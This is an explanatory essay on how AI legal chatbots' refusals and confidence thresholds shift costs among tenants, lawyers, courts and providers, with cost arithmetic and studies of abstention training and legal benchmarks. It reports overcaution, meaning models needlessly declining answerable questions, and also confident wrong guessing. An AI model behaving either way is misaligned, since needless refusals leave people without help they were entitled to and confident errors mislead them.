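# Who bears the cost when AI systems abstain on hard legal questions

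## What it means for an AI system to decline a legal question

People with legal problems, and many lawyers, now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT legal questions. These systems sometimes give a wrong answer in the same confident tone as a right one. One remedy is to have them decline questions they would probably get wrong. This reduces errors, but whoever needed the answer must then find it elsewhere or go without. The burden may fall on the person who asked, or it may pass to a lawyer, a charity, a court or the company that provides the system.

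### A tenant with five days

A hypothetical tenant in Jacksonville, Florida, is being sued by her landlord, who wants to evict her over unpaid rent. A process server hands her the papers on a Monday. She has no lawyer, so she is a *self-represented* (or "pro se") *litigant*, as is common in American state courts. *Legal Information vs. Legal Advice* (Greacen, 2022) cites studies in which 76 percent of civil cases outside family law had at least one such party. She believes that the notice her landlord had to give her before suing was flawed, and that evening she asks a chatbot whether the flaw gives her a defense, which in this example it does.

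Florida's official court form, *Form 1.923 Eviction Summons/Residential*, gives a tenant five days, excluding weekends and legal holidays, to file written reasons against the eviction with the court clerk and pay the clerk the rent the landlord claims. A tenant who disputes the amount can file a motion asking the court to set it. Under the Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), a tenant who neither pays nor files that motion in time loses every defense except having paid, and the landlord can get an immediate default judgment, which is a win without a hearing. One tenant argued before the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2016) that her notice was flawed, but lost because she had filed her motion about the rent six days after receiving the papers.

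So asking about the deposit matters more than the question she typed. A chatbot could accurately tell her that a flawed notice is a defense, and she could still lose her home because she didn't know about the deposit.

A correct answer explains that she has a defense, but that to keep it she must, by the following Monday, file her reasons and either pay the deposit or file the motion. A wrong answer assures her that the flaw defeats the landlord's case and that she can raise it at the hearing, which never takes place. In a bare refusal, the chatbot says only that it cannot give legal advice and that she should consult an attorney. A fuller refusal also declines to judge her defense, but it explains the deadline and the deposit and gives the number of the local legal aid office, which helps people who cannot pay. That explanation can be short. Jacksonville Area Legal Aid's leaflet for tenants,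 *Eviction for Unpaid Rent*, covers both requirements and the penalty for missing them in three sentences.

Under the Florida rules, the costs would fall roughly like this:

| Reply | Tenant | Landlord | Court | Legal aid office | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Her time and the rent deposit | A contested case | A hearing | Nothing | Computing costs |
| Wrong answer | Possibly her home | Little, or legal fees if she fights on a baseless point | Mistaken filings to sort out | A harder case, after judgment | Complaints, perhaps a lawsuit |
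| Bare refusal | A search against the clock, possibly her home | Little | Questions at the clerk's counter | A caller who may come too late | Almost nothing |
| Refusal with deadline and referral | Her time, the deposit and a phone call | A contested case, if she files | A hearing, if she files | Staff time, while she can still act | Keeping deadlines and referrals accurate |

The *cost of refusal* is what the user loses by getting no answer instead of a correct one. This tenant could lose an hour on the phone or her apartment, depending on whom she reaches by Monday. A wrong answer can harm her just as much, but it is still worse than a refusal, because after a refusal she knows she has to keep looking.

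Wrong answers also make work for people who never used the chatbot. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations (here, mostly invented or misdescribed legal sources). Of these matters, 1,264 are from 2026. Someone has to check the citations in each, and judges then have to hold hearings and decide on sanctions.

The provider, by contrast, has an incentive to give a bare refusal, which costs it the least, at least so long as no court finds that it owed the tenant a *duty of care*, a legal duty to take reasonable care whose breach makes a person liable for the resulting harm. The fourth reply costs the provider more and moves part of the burden to the legal aid office. A *deferral* passes a declined question to a named person or service that will deal with it, so the reply becomes one only if the office takes her on, and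 a phone number alone is not enough.

### Abstention and policy refusal

An AI system's *refusal* can be either an *abstention* or a *policy refusal*. In an abstention, the system gives no substantive answer because its confidence is too low or because it lacks the facts or legal sources it needs. In a policy refusal, a rule or the system's training bars the subject, however confident the system is. If a tenant asks about a notice and gets a one-line refusal, it could be either. She might find out by pasting in the text of the notice. If the system then answers, the first reply was probably an abstention; if it repeats the same line, a policy refusal is more likely.

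OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behavior, covers the two matters under separate headings. On legal, medical and financial topics, the model should give information but not definitive advice that a licensed professional would be better placed to give, and it should briefly refer the user to qualified help. This is a narrow policy limit. A model asked whether to buy a certain stock violates the rules if it cites its lack of a license and then offers only generalities.

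Another passage, on uncertainty, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking makes sense for a question with one part, but the tenant's question has at least two parts. A hedged reply that misjudged her notice but gave the correct deadline would serve her better than no answer. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), OpenAI has since revised the document, adding a section in August 2026 on being clear about capabilities and limits.

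Askell and Carlsmith write in *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's counterpart, that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". They include answering legal questions poorly out of excessive caution among the failures they want to avoid. They also want the model to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. By that standard, the bare refusal helps the tenant only by letting them know to look elsewhere.

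Published terms are a poor guide to what a chatbot will do. When OpenAI reworded its usage policies in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated a ban on legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that ChatGPT kept giving legal advice, including draft contracts, to anyone who asked.

People confuse abstention with policy refusal partly because the wording is often identical and partly because researchers use one word for both. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer. Under its scheme, a system should abstain if the question is unanswerable, if confidence in the reply is too low, or if the question or reply conflicts with human values. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a large set of test questions, excludes refusals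 on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. Under the broad definition, a model's abstentions might rise because it has got better at detecting its own errors, or merely because its owner has tightened a rule.

Abstentions and policy refusals can also get mixed up within a single experiment. Demir's test measures whether models abstain when the right legal source is missing, but one provider's content filter blocked a passage from a criminal case. That was a policy refusal, and Demir left the item out of that model's results.

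The overlap may also arise from the model's internal activity. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work that compares this activity on prompts the model refuses with its activity on closely matched prompts it answers. The average difference gives a "direction", and adding more of it to the model's activity produces more refusals. The paper finds that the directions for different kinds of refusal partly overlap. It also discusses an earlier experiment by Son and colleagues, in which refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety had distinct directions, but pushing the model along either one increased needless refusals by a similar amount. If this carries over to law, training a model to refuse dangerous requests could also make it refuse eviction questions it could have answered.

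### What makes a legal question hard

Sometimes the question leaves out necessary facts, as when the tenant asks whether her notice was valid without saying what it contained. Kirichenko and colleagues call this "underspecified context". In their example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. Two reasoning models they tested, both now old, often made up the missing details and answered anyway.

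The legal authority, meaning the statute or court decision that would support an answer, may also be missing or wrong. For example, a chatbot may need a ruling on home rentals but find only one on shop leases. The risk is that it will use the closest authority it has. In 933 of the court matters on Demir's tracker, someone had cited a real source for a proposition it does not support. To test for this error, Demir took 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each with a list of candidate holdings (statements of what the cited court had decided). In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct response is that none of the holdings fits.

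Whether an AI system should decline a legal question depends on what information it has. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, treats abstention as a useful safeguard when a model has only its memory to rely on, and as a failure of reasoning when it has the full legal text. With the full text, the older model GPT-4o gave a wrong answer only 1.33 percent of the time, but it abstained too often, which reduced the number of questions it got right.

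The law itself can also be unsettled, as when two appeals courts disagree about whether a small error invalidates a notice and no higher court has ruled. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide*, argue that this uncertainty lies in the law, so no amount of training data would remove it. Their cases come from three overlapping treaties on marine life, which leave open how the duties to share benefits from indigenous knowledge fit together. They want systems to give a definite answer where the law is clear, set out the competing obligations where it is not, and admit that the answer may be incomplete where the search may have missed something. Setting out the competing obligations isn't really an abstention, because an explanation of how the courts disagree can be a complete and correct answer, and a system could give it with high confidence.

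Last, the system may not know the jurisdiction. The five-day deposit rule is Florida law, but the tenant never mentions Florida. Users may leave out the state because they don't realize it matters. The system can usually find out by asking one question.

These difficulties differ in who could remove them, and that affects who ought to bear the consequences of the refusal. The tenant can supply her state and the text of her notice in a minute, if someone asks her. A provider with a better legal database might be able to supply the missing court decision, which she can't. If the law itself is unsettled, nobody in the conversation can resolve it.

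### Legal information and legal advice

Courts have long had a way to decline a legal question while still helping the person who asked it. In 1995, Greacen, a former court administrator, proposed that court staff should give *legal information*, meaning facts about the law and the legal process, but not *legal advice*, meaning advice about what a person should do to further their own interests. By 2022, 38 states and the District of Columbia had policies or training based on this distinction. *Legal advice vs. legal information*, a public guide from the National Center for State Courts, describes advice as strategy.

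Greacen's rule of thumb is that staff answer questions that begin with who, what, when, where or how, and decline "should" or "whether" questions. The test is rough, since "How should I serve someone?" contains "should", yet Illinois Courts' *Deskcard Info to Patrons* has staff answer it by listing the approved methods and leaving the choice to the person asking. The card defines advice as guidance on a person's rights and obligations in light of their particular facts. The tenant's question calls for advice under that definition because someone has to apply the law to her notice.

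Many courts let staff calculate deadlines for people because the rules for counting days are confusing. Staff may also refer people to a legal aid office, though not to a particular lawyer. Everything in the fourth reply is therefore information rather than legal advice. A rule against legal advice explains why a chatbot might decline to judge the tenant's defense, but it does not explain the bare refusal. Greacen tells staff who get a question they may not answer to find one they may and answer that instead.

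Greacen's reason for separating legal information from legal advice does not fully apply to chatbots. Court staff do not give advice because they serve both sides and must stay impartial. A chatbot company is not hearing the case, and its concern is licensing law, since US states prohibit the *unauthorized practice of law*, which means doing legal work for others without a license. Even some courts make exceptions. Maryland's self-help centers give advice as well as information, and Greacen, who watched them work, thought the advice helped people, although he could not reconcile it with the court's neutrality. In the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, the lawyers' regulator expressly allows automated services to provide legal information.

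### Counting refusals

In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a set level, called the *threshold*. The right threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal.

Suppose 100 tenants put eviction questions to an AI system that can decline to answer. It answers 80 of them and gets 4 wrong. Its *coverage*, the share of all questions that it answers, is 80 percent. Its *selective risk*, the error rate among the questions that it answers, is 5 percent. Now suppose it would have answered 12 of the 20 declined questions correctly. By declining, it spared 8 tenants a wrong answer but denied 12 a correct one. Each of those 12 refusals is a *false abstention*, a refusal to answer a question that the system would have got right. Selective risk doesn't count false abstentions, so a company can advertise a 5 percent error rate without disclosing them.

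Definitions vary a little between studies. Demir counts an abstention as false whenever the right holding was among the options, whether or not the model would have picked it.

Abstaining below a confidence threshold relies on *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated system, answers given at 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. If the system is overconfident, wrong answers clear the threshold and reach users, and if it is underconfident, it often declines questions it would have answered correctly.

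How much a false abstention matters depends on who is asking. In Demir's account, an unnecessary abstention "costs a lawyer an extra lookup", while a wrong citation can end up in a court filing. That is a fair description for a lawyer with a research database open, but the tenant has no database and her deadline is Monday.

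## How a confidence threshold trades wrong answers for refusals

Since a needless refusal hurts the tenant far more than the lawyer, the two should want different confidence thresholds. A rule from 1970 gives a way to calculate each one.

### Deriving the rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer to a question is right. Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs *L* and a refusal costs *R*. An answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Refusing costs *R* for certain. Answering is therefore at least as good as refusing when (1 − *p*) × *L* ≤ *R*, and rearranging this gives the threshold:

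*p* ≥ 1 − *R*/*L*

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, now known as Chow's rule.

The threshold depends only on how much harm a refusal does relative to a wrong answer. If refusals do no harm, the threshold is 1 and the system should answer only when it is certain. If a refusal does as much harm as a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. The rule doesn't need an exact probability. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, so the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

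According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), people who apply abstention rules usually don't know the costs of wrong answers and refusals. These costs can also vary from case to case, so *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives each case its own refusal cost, and therefore its own threshold. With legal questions, the cost also depends on who is asking, and the provider, which sets the threshold, has its own costs.

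### One thousand questions

These figures are invented. A wrong answer costs any user $3,000. Some users can pay a lawyer $300 to handle a question the system declines, so for them *R* is $300 and the threshold is 1 − 300/3,000, or 0.90. Others can't afford a lawyer and would do nothing, which costs them $1,500 on average, so their threshold is 0.50. The provider loses $100 in complaints and refunds over a wrong answer and $1 in goodwill over a refusal, so it wants a threshold of 0.99.

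Now 1,000 questions arrive. The system's confidence is 0.995 on 400 of them, 0.93 on 300, 0.70 on 200 and 0.30 on the last 100, and it is perfectly calibrated. With the threshold at 0.90, it answers the first 700 and gets 23 wrong. If none of the users has a lawyer, those errors cost them $69,000 and the 300 refusals cost them $450,000, which makes $519,000. The same arithmetic fills in the rest:

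| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Loss if no user has a lawyer | Loss if every user has one | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 99.5% | $906,000 | $186,000 | $800 |
| 0.90 | 700 | 23 | 96.7% | $519,000 | $159,000 | $2,600 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 83 | 90.8% | $399,000 | $279,000 | $8,400 |
| None | 1,000 | 153 | 84.7% | $459,000 | $459,000 | $15,300 |

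Each party does best at a different confidence threshold. The system with the highest accuracy on the questions it answers is the worst for people without lawyers, even compared with a system that never refuses. It declines 600 questions, 449 of which it would have answered correctly.

The two groups of users have different interests in only 200 questions, those with a confidence of 0.70. Answering one of these carries an expected loss of $900, which is more than a lawyer's fee but less than the cost of doing nothing, so a refusal helps users who would then hire a lawyer and hurts those who would do nothing. Both groups are better off with an answer at 0.93, where the expected loss is $210, and without one at 0.30, where it is $2,100. The provider would refuse even the questions at 0.93, because answering one costs it $7 on average and refusing costs $1. Setting the threshold at 0.99 instead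 of 0.50 saves the provider $7,600 and costs users without lawyers another $507,000.

Making the provider pay for its errors would not fix this by itself. If a court held it liable for the full $3,000 per error while each refusal still cost it $1, its threshold would rise to 0.9997. It would then decline all 1,000 questions, even those it gets right 995 times in 1,000, and users without lawyers would lose $1.5 million. The provider's threshold would match theirs only if a refusal cost it half as much as an error.

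The example is simplified. Real users don't act on every answer, and a person without a lawyer may suffer more from a wrong answer than a person whose lawyer might catch it. If *L* were $15,000 for users without lawyers and *R* stayed at $1,500, they would want a threshold of 0.90 as well. The threshold therefore depends on how bad doing nothing is compared with acting on a mistake, and poverty alone does not determine it.

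### The risk–coverage curve

A provider can draw a *risk–coverage curve* by lowering the threshold in small steps and plotting the selective risk against the coverage at each one. In the example, the error rate is 0.5 percent at 40 percent coverage, 3.3 percent at 70, 9.2 percent at 90 and 15.3 percent at full coverage. A system that refused questions at random would have a flat curve, with 15.3 percent of its answers wrong however many questions it refused.

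How far the curve drops below that flat line depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was the highest value the network gave to any label. The other came from running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measuring how much the output varied. When the system answered 60 percent of the time, its error rate was 10 percent with the first score and more than 20 percent with the second. A better score can therefore reduce errors without adding refusals, which benefits the provider and both kinds of user.

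The curve shows which combinations of error rate and coverage are available, but not which to choose. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common approaches. One caps the error rate and answers as many questions as possible, and the other fixes the share of questions answered and makes as few errors as possible. Neither requires a numerical penalty for refusing. Geifman and El-Yaniv count that as an advantage because meaningful penalties are often hard to work out, citing the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver.

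But a cap on errors implies a price for refusals, even if the provider has never considered what they cost. If the provider in the example promised an error rate of 1 percent, it could answer the 400 easiest questions but only 33 of the 300 at 0.93. Declining the other 267 makes sense for users only if a refusal costs them less than $210, and in the example it costs every user more.

### Error-rate guarantees

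A provider that wants to promise a maximum error rate can set its threshold using held-out data, which are questions with known answers that the model did not train on. Geifman and El-Yaniv sort these questions by the model's confidence, try a cutoff in the middle, and count the errors above it. Because a sample can look good by luck, they use that count to calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible. If this ceiling is below the target, they lower the cutoff so the system answers more questions, and if it is above, they raise the cutoff. They repeat this, halving the range of possible cutoffs each time, until the ceiling is close to the target. In their experiments, they accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance that the true error rate would exceed the ceiling.

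A test on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, used about 5,000 pictures to set the threshold and another 5,000 to check it. With a target error rate of 1 percent, the system answered 78.6 percent of the time and was wrong on 0.92 percent of its answers. With a target of 5 percent, it answered 96 percent of the time and was wrong on 4.86 percent of its answers. At all six targets tested, the error rate stayed under the calculated ceiling.

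Guaranteeing a low error rate takes a lot of labelled data. For a single fixed cutoff, the system would have to answer 688 held-out questions without a mistake to rule out an error rate above 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence. Pictures of cats and trucks are cheap to label, but a lawyer has to write or check the answer to each legal question. The guarantee would also apply only to the mix of topics and states tested, so a guarantee for Florida evictions alone would take hundreds of Florida eviction questions.

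*Conformal* methods also use held-out data, but they typically produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A system can then abstain whenever the set contains more than one answer. These methods, too, usually assume that the held-out questions are representative of later ones.

Miscalibration causes harm when a provider skips this step and applies Chow's rule directly to the confidence the system reports. Suppose the 300 questions at 0.93 in the example really have an 80 percent chance of a correct answer. At a threshold of 0.90, the error rate among answered questions is then 8.9 percent instead of 3.3. Users with lawyers lose $276,000 and would have done better at a threshold of 0.99. Users without lawyers are still better off with the answers, since a one-in-five chance of losing $3,000 costs less than doing nothing. *Multiple Reject Thresholds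 for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best policy when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. A legal AI system could set separate thresholds by topic or state if its confidence is more inflated in some than in others.

The held-out method works despite this problem because it uses confidence scores only to rank the questions. The guaranteed error rate holds even if every score is far too high. But if the scores rank the questions poorly, the system refuses more of them.

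Neither approach is reliable if the questions change. Geifman and El-Yaniv's proof assumes that new questions come from the same source as the held-out ones. If a legislature shortens a deadline, some of the held-out answers become wrong. The mixture of questions can also change while the law stays the same. Suppose the system again answers 700 questions at a threshold of 0.90 and its confidence is still accurate, but it now has a confidence of 0.995 on 100 of them and 0.93 on the other 600. The error rate rises from 3.3 to 6.1 percent. A provider could cause such a change by tuning a tool on lawyers' questions and then opening it to the public.

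Even when a guarantee holds, it applies only to the average error rate across all the questions the system answers. In the original example, the 3.3 percent averages 0.5 percent on the easiest questions and 7 percent on the next group, so people whose questions tend to fall in the second group face twice the advertised risk.

### Why training rewards guessing

Most people who ask a chatbot a legal question never see an explicit confidence threshold. The model either answers or declines. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that models nonetheless behave as if they had one. They put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to four models, recorded each model's confidence, and asked again with "abstain" as an extra option. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second. They used the results to estimate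 the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain. One model, Gemma 3 27B, also abstained less when they strengthened its internal signal for confidence and more when they weakened it.

Training affects where that implicit threshold lies, and the usual way of scoring models pushes it toward zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student sitting an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, and "I don't know" earns none, so the student should always guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the paper examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers choose data and methods partly by these scores, so the finished models tend to guess too. Giving a model a search tool doesn't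 remove the incentive, because a guess still scores better than a blank when the search finds nothing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than *t* confident, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

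This is Chow's rule in points instead of dollars. Compared with a right answer, a refusal loses 1 point and an error loses 1/(1 − *t*), so 1 − *R*/*L* equals *t*. The users without lawyers in the example would want a deduction of 1 point per error, those with lawyers 9, and the provider 99. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but they call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the group of users. They prefer arbitrary penalties that everyone can see. That is reasonable for a test of whether a model can adjust its caution at all, but a company releasing a legal chatbot still has to choose a threshold.

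Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated confidence thresholds on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more when the threshold was higher, but not nearly enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by declining every question.

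The researchers then added a safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. This lowered every model's score under ordinary scoring, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. When the prompt stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The researchers concede that real users rarely state a threshold, and a tenant facing eviction would not tell a chatbot how many points to deduct for a mistake.

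### Training with penalties

If models respond weakly to penalties in a prompt, developers can put the penalties into the training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) did this in *Honesty over Accuracy* after finding that penalties in prompts had little effect. They told 11 models from 2024 and 2025 that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for an error. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty. In one arithmetic problem, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply and then gave a wrong number. The penalties affected some models only on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5 to 21 percent.

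This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models follow an instruction to abstain below a given confidence, but the tasks differed. Kumaran's team had the model rate its confidence and compare the rating with a stated cutoff, whereas here the model had to work out what a 25-point penalty implied.

The training method, called Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducts a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard competition mathematics, each with a different penalty, and tested them on 2,538 problems with 16 attempts at each. For each copy, they also checked how often the copy trained without a penalty correctly answered the problems that copy declined at least half the time.

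| Penalty | Implied threshold | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering | Unpenalized copy's success on the declined problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 75.2% |

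A penalty of 1 removes almost half the errors and lowers the share of correct answers by less than one percentage point. The last increase, from 5 to 10, removes another 2.5 points of errors but lowers the share of correct answers by 19 points. The most cautious copy regularly declined 878 problems, which the unpenalized copy solved about three times in four.

The cautious copy was right to decline them under its own scoring, because the penalty for a wrong answer was ten times the reward for a right one. If we apply the example's invented costs to these results, the best penalty for users depends on whether they have lawyers. For people without lawyers, 1,000 questions would cost about $279,000 at a penalty of 1, $344,000 with no penalty and $598,000 at a penalty of 10. For people with lawyers, the cost would be lowest at a penalty of 10, at about $186,000. The results come from mathematics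 problems with definite answers, so the dollar figures illustrate the tradeoff but are not predictions about legal work.

Results on medical questions show that a high threshold can make a weak system refuse almost every question. The researchers trained an even smaller model, which got only half the questions right without a penalty. At a penalty of 5, it answered 7 percent of them, with 87 percent accuracy. At a penalty of 10, which put the threshold at about 0.91, it declined more than 99 percent. No version of the model had reached about 91 percent accuracy, even on the questions it chose to answer. A provider that demands 99 percent confidence from a system that knows little local law should expect it to refuse nearly every question about that law.

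In the medical tests, the researchers also gave long patient descriptions to models that had trained on short recall questions. The unpenalized model did slightly better on these than on the recall questions. However, the model with a penalty of 2 answered more often, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 25 to 27 percent. The increase was small, but caution learned on one kind of question did not fully carry over to another.

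Some of the lost answers can be recovered. On the mathematics problems, the penalized copies did better than a model that had learned to state its confidence and then abstained below the matching threshold. At a penalty of 10, the two made almost the same number of errors, but the penalized copy declined 34 percent of the problems while the confidence-stating model declined 55 percent. The researchers also passed each declined problem down a chain of progressively less cautious copies. When the chain stopped before the unpenalized copy, it got 88.5 percent of the problems right and 6.9 percent wrong, and declined 4.6 percent. These results are close to those of the copy with a penalty of 1 on its own.

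A person who gets a refusal can learn little from its wording about whether the model would have answered correctly. In 44 abstentions on logic puzzles, the models most often cited time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long." The wording was similar whether abstaining had prevented an error or left unsolved a problem that a less cautious copy of the model could usually solve.

A provider with many kinds of users would ideally have one model that adjusts its caution to each. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to build one by varying the penalty during training and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. With current methods, a provider that wants to treat the tenant and the lawyer differently may need to run two models, or else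 pick one threshold and decide whose losses to minimize.

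## How often AI systems abstain correctly on legal tasks

A confidence threshold protects users only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. On legal tasks, whether it does depends heavily on how plausible the wrong answer looks. In one study, models given documents unrelated to a question declined to answer 95 percent of the time. In another, ten models were asked to choose from a list of similar court rulings that left out the right one, and seven picked a ruling anyway more than half the time.

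### An early study of human rights cases

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, ran what they believe was the first systematic study of selective prediction on legal text. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated someone's rights. Their models used the facts of a case to predict which of 14 articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the court had found violated. A model could abstain on one article and answer on another.

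The researchers combined five language models, four training methods and four confidence scores into 80 systems, which they compared on each of three versions of the task. One score was the probability of the model's preferred label, and the other three came from repeated runs of the model. The scores from repeated runs were better at separating right predictions from wrong ones in all three versions. Geifman and El-Yaniv had compared the same two approaches on photographs and found the opposite, so a provider can't assume that a score that works well on one kind of data will work well on another.

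Models trained on legal documents ranked their predictions better than a general model did. Among the smaller legal models, though, those trained on more of this court's documents were more overconfident, perhaps because they had learned accidental patterns. The largest model was the most accurate, but it was overconfident on the harder versions of the task. The best remedy was to penalize a model during training for being more confident in a wrong prediction than in a right one. This made abstention more reliable without reducing accuracy, although it helped less with articles that the court rarely finds violated.

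These models only classified cases that had already been decided, and courts often finalize their written account of the facts after they know the outcome. A lawyer who asks an AI system for a supporting case has a different problem, because the system may not have found the right case.

### When the right ruling is missing

Demir's test from October 2026 is closer to that problem. It adapts CaseHOLD, an existing set of passages, each with five similarly worded holdings to choose from. Demir added a sixth option to every item for when none of the holdings fits. The right holding is missing from 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

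Six of the ten models were *generative*, meaning that they write text, as chatbots do. The other four were *decision models*, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing. The last column of this table follows from Demir's other figures:

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Declined when the right one was listed | Wrong holding, all items |
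|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | Decision | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | Decision | 41.0% | 9.5% | 20% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision | 56.5% | 1.8% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generative | 37.8% | 4.2% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Generative | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34% |
| Mistral Small 2603 | Generative | 65.1% | 7.7% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Generative | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36% |
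| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Generative | 81.1% | 2.6% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Generative | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48% |

Across all items, Jev and Gemini picked a wrong holding about equally often. Jev picked a holding in only 30 percent of the items that had no right one, the lowest rate, but it was less accurate than Gemini when the right holding was available. Jev needlessly declined about 955 items and Gemini about 153, so a lawyer using Jev would do far more extra checking for almost no reduction in wrong citations.

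A model can score high on the ordinary test and still fail to detect that the right answer is missing. With the original five options, pplx-decider and Gemini tied at 88 percent. With the right holding removed, pplx-decider picked a wrong one in 57 percent of items and Gemini in 38 percent. Part of that gap comes from where each model's threshold for declining lies. Users can adjust a decision model's threshold, and when pplx-decider declined as many answerable items as Gemini did, it identified 58 percent of the items with no right holding, compared with Gemini's 62 percent.

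Asking a generative model how sure it is does not help much by itself. In a trial with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna stated its confidence in each answer. When none of the holdings was right but it picked one anyway, its stated confidence averaged 91 percent. Abstaining when confidence was below 90 percent removed many of the wrong picks, but a provider would need labelled legal data to find a cutoff that works.

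Demir also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and the results illustrate how accuracy can rise even as a model guesses more. Before training, it picked a holding in 22 percent of the items where none was right and declined 58 percent of the items it should have answered. After training on the correct answers, it needlessly declined only 7 percent and its accuracy rose from 44 to 75 percent, but it picked a holding in 38 percent of the items where none was right.

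### What a wrong citation costs

Demir's *agreement gate* accepts Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, chooses the same option. A person reviews the rest. On 3,720 items that Demir had not used for tuning, the gate cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items. Unnecessary reviews, in which the right holding was on the list, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The computing cost rose by about 1 percent. The lawyer therefore does roughly one unnecessary review for each wrong citation avoided, in addition to the reviews where the holding is missing.

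Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. Demir calls this ratio *k* and scores each system by adding its unnecessary reviews to *k* times its wrong citations. It does much the same work as *L*/*R* in Chow's rule, except that a refusal costs nothing when the right holding is missing. Applying the formula to 100 items gives these costs, measured in unnecessary reviews:

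| Policy | *k* = 1 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini with the agreement gate | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| A person reviews every item | 69 | 69 | 69 |

If the two errors count the same (*k* = 1), the agreement gate is not worth having. Demir found that the cheap decision model d1-ultra did nearly as well alone as any combination. At *k* = 5, some combination of two models was best for every pair tested. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs sent more than half of the items to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2 percent or less, but the system saved the lawyer little work. Once *k* passes about 6, the agreement gate is worse than having a person review everything.

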